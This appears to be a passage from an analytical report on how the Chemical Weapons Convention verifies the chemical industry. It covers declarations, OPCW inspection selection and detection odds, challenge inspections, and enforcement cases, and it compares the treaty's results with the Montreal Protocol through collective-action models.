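The 24 parties with Schedule 1 facilities include the United States and China but also Singapore, Serbia and Slovakia. Most have only one, often a laboratory that makes small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks and detectors. Sites in the other categories are distributed more like the chemical industry, though OPCW does not break down its published totals by country. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, notes that China received its 500th industry inspection in 2024. Those 500 were about a tenth of all the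 industry inspections OPCW had made by then, but that fraction is only a rough guide to China's share of the sites.

Many parties have almost nothing to report. For 2024, Panama, Seychelles and Sri Lanka declared only national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals and no sites, while China, India and the United States declared sites in every category.

The OPCW's filing record goes back to 1997, but it counts parties rather than sites. The number of parties declaring some activity rose from 85 for 2022 to 88 for 2023 and 90 for 2024. This could mean that industry has spread, or only that governments have become better at finding what was already there. A count of sites would have the same weakness, since it would omit hidden plants like those that made CFC-11.

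### From the company to the OPCW

Suppose a British company used three tonnes of thiodiglycol to make ink in 2024. That is above the one-tonne threshold, so the company reports the amount to the British government and does not deal with the OPCW at this stage. Each party to the convention must set up a national authority, which collects the figures and sends them to the OPCW, and it needs a law that requires companies to report. According to *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation*, Britain does not normally ratify a treaty until Parliament has passed the necessary laws.

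The government combines the company's figures with those from other firms, universities and its own laboratories. The UK Government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* sets out the timetable. Declarations about the past year are due within 90 days of its end, and Britain filed its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025. If the company expects to use as much thiodiglycol in 2026, the government must declare this at least 60 days before the year begins. Britain filed its forecasts for 2026 on 23 September 2025.

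Britain also reports national totals for the production, use and trade of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. The UK Government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) explains that the government applies no minimum quantity to these totals, so they include even small imports.

OPCW officials check whether the declaration is internally consistent and consistent with earlier years, and whether the trade figures match those from the other country. If the ink maker bought its thiodiglycol in Germany, the German export figure should match the British import figure. The company would not face a routine inspection for its thiodiglycol at three tonnes a year, but it could at 12 tonnes.

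The trade comparison is the check meant to catch diverted chemicals, but the exporting and importing governments' figures often disagree. In 2023, they disagreed for 567 of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold, or 70 per cent. Most of these mismatches are probably clerical. A ship can leave in December and arrive in January, or two customs offices can classify the same drum differently. But with so many innocent mismatches, a real diversion would be hard to notice.

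Inspectors also find mistakes in site declarations, typically careless or incomplete forms. In 2024, they recommended adding information to the declaration after 108 of the 200 industry inspections. Three more visits were to sites that were open to inspection only because their forms had been filled in wrongly. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties about compliance that year, though 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention.

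Late filing is common, but less so than for 2003. OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) shows that 48 parties were late with their declarations for 2003, 8 for 2018 and 20 for 2023. Half of the 20 missed the deadline by more than a month. Another eight parties had declared activities for 2022 but filed nothing for 2023, so the OPCW had to ask whether the activities had stopped. Tonga had still not submitted the initial declaration that every party must submit on joining.

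Some filings in the OPCW's latest record have unusual dates. Kuwait declared its 2024 activities on 30 March 2026, almost a year late, and Uzbekistan declared its own on 5 December 2024, before the year had ended.

Having no law to implement the convention is a more serious problem than declaring late, because without one a national authority can only ask companies for their figures. According to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 130 of the 193 parties have laws covering all the basic measures, which include definitions, controls on chemicals and penalties. Another 36 have laws covering some of them, and 27 have reported no law. All but one party has a national authority. These figures rely on governments' own reports, and only nine of the 27 answered the OPCW's latest request for information.

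Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's Director of Verification, told a meeting of its advisers on AI that almost a third of parties had yet to pass implementing laws, according to OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2025). Her figure is closer to the 63 parties that lack a full set of laws than to the 27 that report none. She said the lack of laws had led to significant underreporting, particularly by parties with sizeable chemical industries. If she is right, the total of 5,502 is too low.

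### How the chemical industry came to accept the treaty

Chemical companies had reasons to resist these requirements. Standfield lists their main worries as compliance costs, inspections, shutdowns, and the loss of confidential business information. A foreign inspector walking through a plant might learn a process that took years to develop.

Governments regularly consulted the chemical industry while drafting the verification rules. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had also published the CFC statistics, represented the American industry, and European and Japanese associations took part too. In September 1989 officials and company representatives from many countries met in Canberra to discuss the treaty. From the late 1980s governments also ran trial inspections at working chemical plants, where governments and companies learned what inspectors needed to see and what a company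 could keep covered.

Negotiators could deal with a few trade associations instead of thousands of companies because the associations' members had similar concerns. Agreement was also easier because the treaty required most companies to report information rather than stop making a product. DuPont had needed the prospect of a new market before it accepted limits on CFCs. A urea producer gave up very little by filling in a form, and its industry became somewhat less associated with chemical warfare.

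The Convention protects trade secrets in two ways. Under managed access, a company can keep sensitive equipment or papers out of view if it finds another way to satisfy the inspectors. A Confidentiality Annex governs what the OPCW may do with the information it receives. The OPCW's annual report still refers to one country that has destroyed its chemical weapons only as "a State Party", because that country's government asked not to be named. This secrecy means that outsiders cannot check most of the declarations, just as they could not check the early CFC figures.

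Trade rules gave companies another reason to want their governments to join the treaty. Parties may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-parties, and since April 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them either. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, these rules put pressure on non-parties by cutting their companies off from customers in member countries.

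The Convention's ban on trade with non-parties put narrower pressure on countries to join than the Montreal Protocol's did, because it exempts Schedule 3 chemicals. A party may sell these to a non-party after obtaining a certificate that states what the buyer will use them for. Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty. In 2023, seven parties declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-parties. Parties reported trade of about 9,300 tonnes in Schedule 2 chemicals that year, less than 2 per cent of the combined total for Schedules 2 and 3.

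### What the lists and thresholds miss

Critics of the schedules point out that a government or terrorist group could use a poison the schedules don't list. Chlorine is the clearest example. Heydenrych notes in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* that the schedules omit it although it can be used as a weapon. Chlorine contains no carbon, so a plant that makes only chlorine is not an OCPF either and can produce any amount without being declared.

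The schedules can also miss new agents. Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed, were not on the schedules when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The treaty has a simplified procedure for changing the lists, under which a proposal passes if the OPCW's Executive Council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. But the parties did not agree to add Novichoks until November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. A chemist could find a new agent in less time than that. Heydenrych warns that AI may help discover classes of compounds that the Convention's lists do not cover.

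The treaty also bans weapons made from unlisted chemicals. Under its general purpose criterion, a Novichok was a chemical weapon before the treaty listed it, and chlorine becomes one when someone intends to gas people with it. But inspectors get no routine declarations that might reveal a weapon made from an unlisted chemical.

The tonnage thresholds are harder to defend, because they reflect the size of a chemical business better than how easily someone could misuse it. A urea plant that makes 500,000 tonnes a year must be declared, although it is built around one high-pressure reaction and would be nearly useless for making nerve agent. A plant that makes 25 tonnes a year of a fluorine-containing drug ingredient may have nothing to declare, yet it could have corrosion-resistant reactors that switch products within weeks, which is what a weapons programme would want. Twenty-five tonnes of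 nerve agent would also be a substantial arsenal.

The industry is moving towards smaller plants of this kind. Browne mentioned highly potent drug ingredients, which patients take in such small doses that a year's supply may weigh very little. She also mentioned chemicals made using living organisms or enzymes. The OCPF rules apply to production "by synthesis", and governments disagree about whether that includes production by engineered yeast. Two countries with identical factories can therefore file different declarations, each believing it has complied. Browne added that better methods of synthesis could let someone make chemical warfare agents in amounts below the current thresholds.

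Lower thresholds would cover more flexible plants but also many harmless ones. Inspectors would visit each site less often, and governments that already underreport would have even more plants to find. The existing thresholds partly reflect a judgment about how much paperwork the system can handle. For plants below the thresholds, the Convention relies on national laws and on any party's right to request a challenge inspection.

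It might be better to select plants by what they could make, based on their equipment and the kind of chemistry they do, instead of by tonnage alone. The OPCW has begun to explore a system based on risk. But a ministry can look up last year's tonnage in a company's accounts, whereas it needs an engineer to judge whether a reactor is suspiciously versatile, and that judgment can be disputed. The parties would also have to agree on what makes a plant risky, and Browne said they have not.

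## How chemical sites are chosen and inspected

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Since about 5,000 sites are open to inspection, most will go decades without a visit. The treaty's negotiators therefore had to decide which sites inspectors should visit most often and how much they could ask to see.

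### How often inspectors come

Inspectors visit the sites that handle the most dangerous chemicals far more often than the rest. The table below compares the visits made in 2025 with the number of sites open to inspection at the end of 2024. The last column uses OPCW figures for 2024. An inspector-day is one inspector working for one day.

| Category | Visits in 2025 | Average gap between visits to a site | Inspector-days per visit |
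|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 2.5 years | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 49 | 4.7 years | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 37 years | 10 |
| OCPF | 130 | 34 years | 8 |

The rules on notice and duration follow a similar order. A visit to a Schedule 3 site or an OCPF may last no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and the government must get at least 120 hours' notice. The treaty allows visits of up to 96 hours at Schedule 2 sites and requires only 48 hours' notice. It sets no standard length for visits to Schedule 1 facilities, because the time inspectors need depends on the risk each facility poses.

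OCPF inspections also started later than the others. The treaty scheduled them to begin in its fourth year, which started in April 2000, unless the parties decided otherwise.

### How the OPCW picks sites

The OPCW chooses Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs by a weighted lottery, usually with software. For Schedule 3 sites, Part VIII of the treaty's Verification Annex requires a random choice weighted by fair geographical spread and by what the OPCW knows about the site, its chemicals and its activities. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the text as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

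If one country has 10 sites and another has 500, an unweighted lottery would select the first country for one visit for every 50 to the second. Weighting by geography narrows that gap, so a site in the country with fewer sites is more likely to be visited than an identical site in the other. Weighting by site characteristics can favour a plant with versatile equipment over one that makes only fertiliser.

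Part IX, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, covers OCPFs. It adds a third factor, proposals from the parties, but leaves them to agree later on how these would work. It also lets the OPCW's staff decide how to divide visits between ordinary OCPFs and those that make chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, unless the parties set the division.

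OCPF declarations are so brief that the OPCW may know very little about a site's reactors before the first visit, which limits how well the lottery can distinguish between sites.

### The ceiling on visits to one country

Parts VIII and IX contain the same limit on how many visits a country can receive. In any year, its Schedule 3 and OCPF visits combined may not exceed 3 plus 5 per cent of the sites it has declared in those two categories, or 20, whichever is lower. The limit reaches 20 when a country has 340 such sites, and does not rise if it builds more.

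| Declared sites | 3 + 5% of sites | Ceiling | Share of sites visited per year | Chance of at least one visit in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% | 89% |
| 200 | 13 | 13 | 6.5% | 49% |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 5.9% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 53 | 20 | 2% | 18% |

The last column is based on the assumption that every site in the country is equally likely to be drawn each year, regardless of earlier draws. With 200 sites and 13 visits a year, a site has a 93.5 per cent chance of not being visited in any one year. Its chance of going ten years without a visit is 0.935 to the tenth power, or 51 per cent, so its chance of at least one visit is 49 per cent.

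The ceiling counts all declared sites, including some too small for inspectors to visit, so the sites open to inspection have slightly better odds of a visit than the table shows. The OPCW might not revisit any site until it has visited all the others, in which case it would take about 15 years to visit 200 sites at the maximum rate, and 50 years to visit 1,000.

Few countries are likely to reach their annual ceiling, because the OPCW makes too few visits. It made 140 visits to Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs in 2025, when 4,815 such sites were open to inspection. If every site were equally likely to be chosen, each would have a 2.9 per cent chance of a visit in a year and about a 26 per cent chance in ten years. A country with 200 sites would receive about six visits a year, less than half of its ceiling. A country with 1,000 sites would receive 29 without a ceiling, but its ceiling is 20.

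For most countries, the OPCW's budget limits inspections more than the per-country ceiling does. The ceiling matters mainly for countries with the largest chemical industries. It protects them from a heavy burden and stops one or two countries from receiving most of the inspections. The drawback is that a plant where prohibited activity is taking place is less likely to be inspected if it is in a country with many other plants.

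### What happens during a visit

Before inspecting an OCPF that makes, for example, 300 tonnes a year of a fluorine-containing pesticide ingredient, the OPCW gives the government at least five days' notice, and the government tells the company. When the inspectors arrive, company staff brief them on the site's layout, activities and safety rules. The treaty limits this briefing to three hours so that it cannot take up the whole day.

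The inspectors then tour the site to check whether the plant matches its declaration and, above all, whether anyone is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. They concentrate on the part of the site that makes the fluorine compound. They can ask to see anything that puzzles them elsewhere on the site, but they and the government have to agree on how much access they get.

The areas that the treaty lets inspectors examine at Schedule 3 sites include the places where raw materials arrive, the pipes that feed the reactor, the outside of the reactor, the control equipment and the waste treatment area. At a pesticide plant, for example, an inspector would want an explanation for much stronger ventilation or more elaborate waste treatment than making pesticides requires.

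Inspectors can learn things from records that they would miss on a tour. If the recipe needs one tonne of a raw material for each tonne of product, and the plant bought 400 tonnes to make its 300 tonnes of pesticide ingredient, the inspectors would want to know what happened to the other 100. But they may see records only if they and the government agree that this would help. The plant also declares its output only as a range, between 200 and 1,000 tonnes, so it could triple production to 900 tonnes and its declaration would still be accurate.

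Inspectors may also take samples to check for scheduled chemicals that the company has not declared. Company staff normally collect the sample while the inspectors watch, and the team can analyse it on site. If doubts remain, the team can send a sample to an outside laboratory, but only with the government's consent. Sampling is uncommon. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports six sampling missions for 2025, or 3 per cent of that year's industry inspections.

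### How companies protect their secrets

The pesticide company can protect its trade secrets through managed access, which governments have a right to use at OCPFs. It can keep papers and equipment out of view, log off computers, and turn off displays. It can also have the chemical analysis limited to checking for scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products, so that inspectors learn nothing else about its recipe from the results.

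Another method is to let inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random. If a site has 20 similar storerooms and the inspectors may enter any five, the company keeps 15 closed but does not know in advance which five they will pick. This method works better against a large operation than a small one, because a company hiding something in one storeroom has a one-in-four chance of exposure, while a company using four has a chance of about 72 per cent.

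Before leaving, the inspectors review their preliminary findings with government representatives. They send the government a factual report within ten days of the visit and submit the final version, with any government comments, to the OPCW's Director-General within 30 days. Most of the problems inspectors recorded in 2024 were errors or omissions in declarations.

### Why a visit may miss a violation

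A clean report means that the inspectors found nothing inconsistent with the site's declaration in the time they had. At an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF), they have at most a day, and the company has five days to prepare. A plant that made something illegal for two weeks in March could clean its reactor long before an inspection in October, and inspectors without samples or purchase records would have little chance of detecting it.

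The chance of catching a violation is therefore lower than the chance of a visit. Suppose inspectors would notice a violation in half of their visits to a guilty site. (I invented this figure, and I don't know of a good estimate.) At the ceiling rate, a guilty site in a country with 200 sites would have a 49 per cent chance of being visited within ten years and a 28 per cent chance of being caught. In a country with 1,000 sites, its chance of being caught would be about 10 per cent.

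Even such low odds may deter a company, because it could lose a profitable business over one illegal batch. In its guidance to companies, the British energy department, DESNZ, describes inspections as a way to build confidence between parties and deter violations, but doesn't claim that inspectors will find every violation.

A government with a weapons programme can keep a site out of the random selection by not declaring it, and Syria did this on a large scale. It joined the treaty in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of the weapons it had declared. But the OPCW repeatedly found the declaration inaccurate and incomplete. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors visit places the old government had concealed. By March 2026, the OPCW had resolved only 7 of 26 issues with Syria's declarations. It thought more than 100 locations might have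 been involved in the programme, and it had visited 20 of them since the previous March.

Inspectors can easily arrive too late even when a government cooperates, as one of the later visits shows. In August 2025, former Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the new authorities to leave them in place, but poor security delayed the visit until late January 2026. By then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that somebody had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, the inspectors found parts that might have come from the cylinders. A hostile government could have used the same delay to clear the whole base.

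### What the inspections cost

Industry inspections took 2,223 inspector-days in 2024, or 63 per cent of the OPCW's total. The organisation has roughly 500 staff, most of whom are not inspectors. It has at least 53 inspectors, because that many took at least one training course between October 2025 and March 2026.

The Russian state news agency TASS reports in *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) that the parties had failed to pay about €20 million in 2026, a quarter of the OPCW's budget. This suggests an annual budget of about €80 million. An industry inspection must cost much less than €400,000, the whole budget divided by 200 inspections, because the budget also pays for laboratories, training, work on old weapons and help for governments.

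The parties decided in 2014 that the OPCW should make 241 industry inspections a year. The OPCW cut the number during the coronavirus pandemic and has been raising it slowly since. It plans 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. In March 2026, the Director-General warned that higher travel costs, poor security and restrictions in some countries might prevent the OPCW from completing that year's inspections.

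Late payments have made this harder. In October 2025 the OPCW used up its reserve, which can fund it for at most about five weeks. In November 2026, according to TASS, the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026) adds that the parties were due to consider changes to the 2027 budget that week, so the OPCW may not carry out all 241 planned inspections.

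### The dispute over where visits should go

Some industrial and developing countries support more inspections. In *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement to the annual conference of the parties, India called 241 inspections a return to the previous level rather than an increase, and suggested using money left over from 2024 if funds ran short. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) also supports restoring the 241 inspections.

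Governments disagree more about which sites those visits should go to. Western governments have generally wanted a larger share to go to OCPFs, which include many of the versatile plants that would suit a weapons programme. The time between visits is also about seven times as long for an OCPF as for a Schedule 2 site.

Many developing countries, including India and China, have argued that inspections should follow the treaty's ranking of chemicals by danger, which puts OCPFs last. A visit to a urea plant takes up the time of companies and officials even when there is nothing to find.

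The ceiling gives countries with smaller chemical industries another reason to object. A country that already receives 20 Schedule 3 and OCPF visits a year cannot receive more, so extra OCPF visits must go to countries below their ceilings. Many of those are developing countries, though some are small industrial ones.

There are so many OCPFs that moving inspections to them from other categories would only slightly shorten the average gap between visits. If the OPCW moved ten visits a year from Schedule 2 sites to OCPFs, the average gap would fall from 34 years to 32 for an OCPF and rise from 4.7 years to 5.9 for a Schedule 2 site. Even if all 41 extra visits in the 2027 plan went to OCPFs, their average gap would still be 26 years.

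Choosing more carefully among OCPFs would probably achieve more. Suppose that 800 of the 4,441 OCPFs open to inspection had equipment suited to making weapons, and that the OPCW sent half of its 130 annual visits to them. Each of the 800 would receive a visit about every 12 years, and each of the others would receive one about every 56 years. The treaty already allows the OPCW to weight its lottery this way, but the parties have not yet agreed on what makes a plant risky.

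### Challenge inspections

The treaty relies on challenge inspections to detect secret plants. A party can ask the OPCW to inspect any location in another party's territory, declared or not, and the accused country cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if at least 31 members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request.

The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It may keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours after they land, though they can monitor vehicles leaving the site during that time. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours to inspect it. The country can also use managed access to protect military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

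No party is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. The OPCW recorded no requests in 2024, although its inspectors continue to train for one.

One reason is that a failed challenge could leave the accuser worse off. Suppose a government is 70 per cent sure that a site contains nerve agent, and expects inspectors to find the agent half of the time if it is there. The inspection would then have a 35 per cent chance of finding it. If inspectors found nothing, the accused country could claim that they had cleared it, even though it might have moved the agent while they waited outside. The accuser might also have to reveal how it learned about the site, and could face a retaliatory request to inspect one of its own military bases. Heydenrych also describes the barrier to an OPCW investigation as high, because the requesting country needs verifiable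 proof.

The right to request a challenge inspection may still deter some violations, but it probably deters less the longer governments decline to use it. They have found other ways to voice their suspicions, most of which require the consent of the country that would be inspected.

For Syria, the parties created special teams to check its declaration, investigate reported attacks and identify those responsible. The team that identifies attackers began work after a decision in 2018, but the Syrian government did not let it into the country until February 2025, after Assad had fallen. It still reached conclusions about several attacks. In its fifth report, published in January 2026, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a pressurised gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. Non-routine missions such as these took 820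 inspector-days in 2024, more than a third of the number spent on all industry inspections.

Ukraine has used technical assistance visits, which a party can request for its own territory. Ukrainian investigators collected grenade and soil samples near the front line, and OPCW teams checked that nobody could have tampered with them. In all three visits for which the OPCW has published reports, two independent laboratories found CS, a tear gas that the convention allows for policing but bans as a method of warfare. Ukraine had asked the OPCW only to identify the chemicals, so it did not determine who had used them. Russia requested assistance of its own in July 2025 and was still discussing the legal and technical terms with the OPCW in March 2026.

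Parties can also ask one another for an explanation through the Executive Council. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania, with support from Guinea-Bissau, used this procedure to question Sudan about reports of chemical weapons in its civil war. Sudan replied, and the countries began a dialogue under the Council's supervision. The OPCW's staff are following reports from the war but have no authority to open an investigation themselves. By March 2026, no party had sent them a request with enough evidence to justify further action.

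## How far the number of producers explains each treaty's results

The Montreal Protocol has ended nearly all the production it limits. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the treaty has stopped 99 per cent of world production of ozone-depleting substances. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives 99.5 per cent. Such figures normally leave out feedstock, which factories may still make without limit.

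The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs released decades ago are still in the air. The level of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

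The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor test of the Montreal Protocol's success because the weather affects it so much. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, after an unusually strong ring of winds kept the Antarctic air isolated. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes a NASA scientist's estimate that the 10.5-million-square-mile hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air still held as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000.

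Researchers now expect the ozone hole to recover by the 2070s, and legal production may be part of the reason for the later date. Governments exempted feedstock on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent of it would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that industry is still slowing the recovery. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) says feedstock and space debris could delay it by up to a decade.

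The Chemical Weapons Convention's clearest result is the destruction of the 72,304 tons of weapons declared by just eight states. Russia held about 40,000 tons and the United States about 28,000, so two governments had to destroy more than nine-tenths of the total. There were few enough destruction plants that inspectors could stay at them while they were running. Both countries still finished years after the final deadline of 2012, Russia in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The part of the Convention with the best record thus involved very few actors, although its industry rules cover thousands of sites.

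### Violations and industry inspections

Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the Convention in 2013. OPCW investigators concluded that its air force dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on Ltamenah in March 2017 and, in April 2018, chlorine on Douma, where 43 people died. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that Syria lost some of its rights under the treaty as a result. According to *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation*, the dispute over Syria was the main reason the review conferences of 2018 and 2023 failed to agree on a final declaration.

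Routine inspections of declared industrial plants, such as those making pesticides, had almost no chance of preventing these attacks. The sarin came from a military programme that Syria had partly hidden, and chlorine is not on the Convention's lists.

Industry inspections were even less likely to detect the Novichok poisonings. The attack in Salisbury in March 2018 targeted Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. He and his daughter survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies involvement. In 2020 an agent of the same family poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. A small laboratory could make enough agent to fill a perfume bottle, and a government planning an assassination would be very unlikely to declare the laboratory.

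The CS gas that the OPCW identified in Ukraine is legal to make for police use. It becomes a violation only when a soldier fires it at an enemy, long after it has left the factory. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, but Russia denies this. Chloropicrin is a Schedule 3 chemical, so inspectors visit some of its producers. But farmers use it to fumigate soil, and an army could take a few tonnes from ordinary stocks without pushing a plant's output outside the broad range it declares. Of all these cases, chloropicrin is the only one that a routine inspection had even a slight chance of detecting.

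Defenders of the inspections can reply that their purpose is to deter civilian industry from weapons work. No routine inspection is publicly known to have exposed a declared plant that was supplying a weapons programme. This may be because the inspections deterred companies, because inspectors missed such plants, or because companies never had any interest in making weapons.

The OPCW's record of about 5,000 industry inspections is decent evidence against widespread diversion, provided the inspectors are good at their work, but poor evidence against a single guilty plant. As a rough calculation, suppose that one site in 1,000 was guilty at any given time, that inspectors chose sites at random, and that they noticed half of the violations at the sites they visited. They should then have caught 5,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 2.5 violators, and the chance of catching none would be about 8 per cent. That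 chance rises to 61 per cent if only one site in 5,000 was guilty, or if one in 1,000 was guilty but inspectors noticed only a tenth of the violations.

Even proof that no plant had diverted chemicals would not show that inspections were the reason, because export controls may have prevented it. In the 1980s Iraq bought ingredients for mustard gas and nerve agents from Western companies, so the danger was real. But governments had begun to tighten export controls by 1985, when exporting countries founded the Australia Group to coordinate them, and OPCW inspections began only in 1997. Separating the effects of inspections and export controls would require a comparison with large chemical industries that nobody inspects, but nearly all countries with such industries have joined the Convention.

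### Why small groups should find cooperation easier

The classic statement of the argument from small numbers is the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a small group, one member may gain so much from a shared benefit that it will pay for all of it. Olson called such a group privileged. Where no member gains that much, members of a small group can still see who is failing to contribute. In a large group nobody notices one missing contribution, so organisers need rewards or penalties that apply to individuals, as when a trade union offers cheap insurance only to its members. The Montreal Protocol used both rewards and penalties, since a country had to join to draw on the Multilateral Fund and to escape the trade bans.

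Small groups also find it easier to organise against a treaty, as the CFC makers did until 1986.

Another economist, Scott Barrett, asked how many states would stay in an environmental treaty if no higher authority could force them to. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he assumed that all states were identical and called a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

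A simplified version of his model has ten countries. Each can cut its pollution at a cost of 2.5, and each country's cut brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If all ten cut, each gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. But a country that stops cutting saves 2.5 and loses only 1, so it is better off by 1.5 if the others keep cutting.

A treaty with three members can hold despite this temptation. Each member gains 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one leaves, the other two would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they stop too, and the country that left gets nothing instead of the 0.5 it would have gained by staying. With four members, each gains 1.5, but if one leaves, the other three still gain by continuing, and the country that left gets 3 without contributing. Membership therefore falls to three. The result is the same with 100 countries, although full cooperation would then be worth 97.5 to each.

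The coalition stays small because a cut costs each country more than it gets back, and because the remaining members cannot credibly threaten to give up their own cuts when one of them leaves. A higher cost can produce a larger coalition. If a cut costs 9.5, the treaty is worthwhile only with all ten countries, so none can safely leave, but each gains only 0.5. Barrett concluded more broadly that treaties of this kind attract many members mainly when they add little to what states would do anyway.

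So the number of countries affects how much the world loses when cooperation fails, but in this version it doesn't affect how many countries cooperate. This differs from the claim that a treaty works because few actors are involved.

### How a trade ban changes the calculation

Barrett later studied treaties that restrict trade with non-members, and he discusses the Montreal Protocol at length in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). To see the effect of such restrictions in the example, suppose that trading the controlled goods with each of its nine partners is worth 0.5 to a country, and that members refuse to trade these goods with non-members. The table shows one country's gain or loss compared with having no treaty.

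| Other countries in the treaty | No trade ban: join | No trade ban: stay out | Trade ban: join | Trade ban: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 9 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

Without a trade ban, a country is always better off by 1.5 staying out of the treaty. With a ban, staying out is better if fewer than six others have joined, and joining is better if more than six have. The last country outside the treaty would lose trade worth 4.5 to avoid a net cost of 1.5.

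Under the trade ban, the first country to join pays for its cuts and also loses its trade with the other nine, so every country might wait for the others to join. A participation threshold removes that risk. If the treaty takes effect only when eight countries have ratified it, those that ratify early don't have to make cuts or give up trade until then. The Montreal Protocol had such a threshold, requiring at least eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption.

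A trade ban doesn't necessarily become weaker when more countries are involved. If a country's trade in these goods is worth 4.5 in total, regardless of how many partners it has, the last holdout faces the same choice among 100 countries as among ten.

In practice, countries differed in how much they needed the trade. Andersen and colleagues point out that much of the CFC use in developing countries was in factories that were owned by multinationals based in member states or made goods for export to rich countries. These factories had a lot to lose if the trade stopped. China and India needed it less because they could make their own CFCs, and DeSombre notes that producers outside the treaty could have formed their own trading bloc. Shortly before the parties created the Fund, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users among developing countries to have joined the treaty.

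In the example, trade might be worth only 1 to a country that can supply itself. That country would still gain 0.5 by staying out, so any payment above 0.5 would make joining the better choice. Richer countries had good reason to pay, because forecasts at the time showed China and India accounting for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008.

### What the United States stood to gain

Barrett's 1994 model depends on each country's cut costing more than that country gains from it. For the United States, official estimates put the gain far above the cost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein bases his explanation of the Montreal Protocol on these estimates in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The figures, which the Environmental Protection Agency produced around the time of ratification, are in billions of 1985 dollars.

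| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US makes the cuts alone | 1,363 | 21 | 1,342 |
| All parties follow the Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

Even if no other country had cut its CFCs, the United States would have gained about 65 times what its own cuts cost. In Olson's terms, the countries of the world were a privileged group, because one member had enough at stake to act alone. Cuts by other countries were worth a further $2.2 trillion to the United States, which helps to explain why it also wanted a treaty. The number of CFC producers matters to this argument only to the extent that it kept the cost down.

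Most of the estimated benefit consists of skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, so it depends heavily on how the agency valued a life and discounted future benefits. But the benefit of acting alone could shrink by 98 per cent and still exceed the cost. The cost was also a forecast, made before anybody had proved the substitutes, but it had some basis. Andersen and colleagues report that a team of American, European and Japanese experts estimated in 1987 that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, and that containing and recycling refrigerants and solvents would be cheaper than that.

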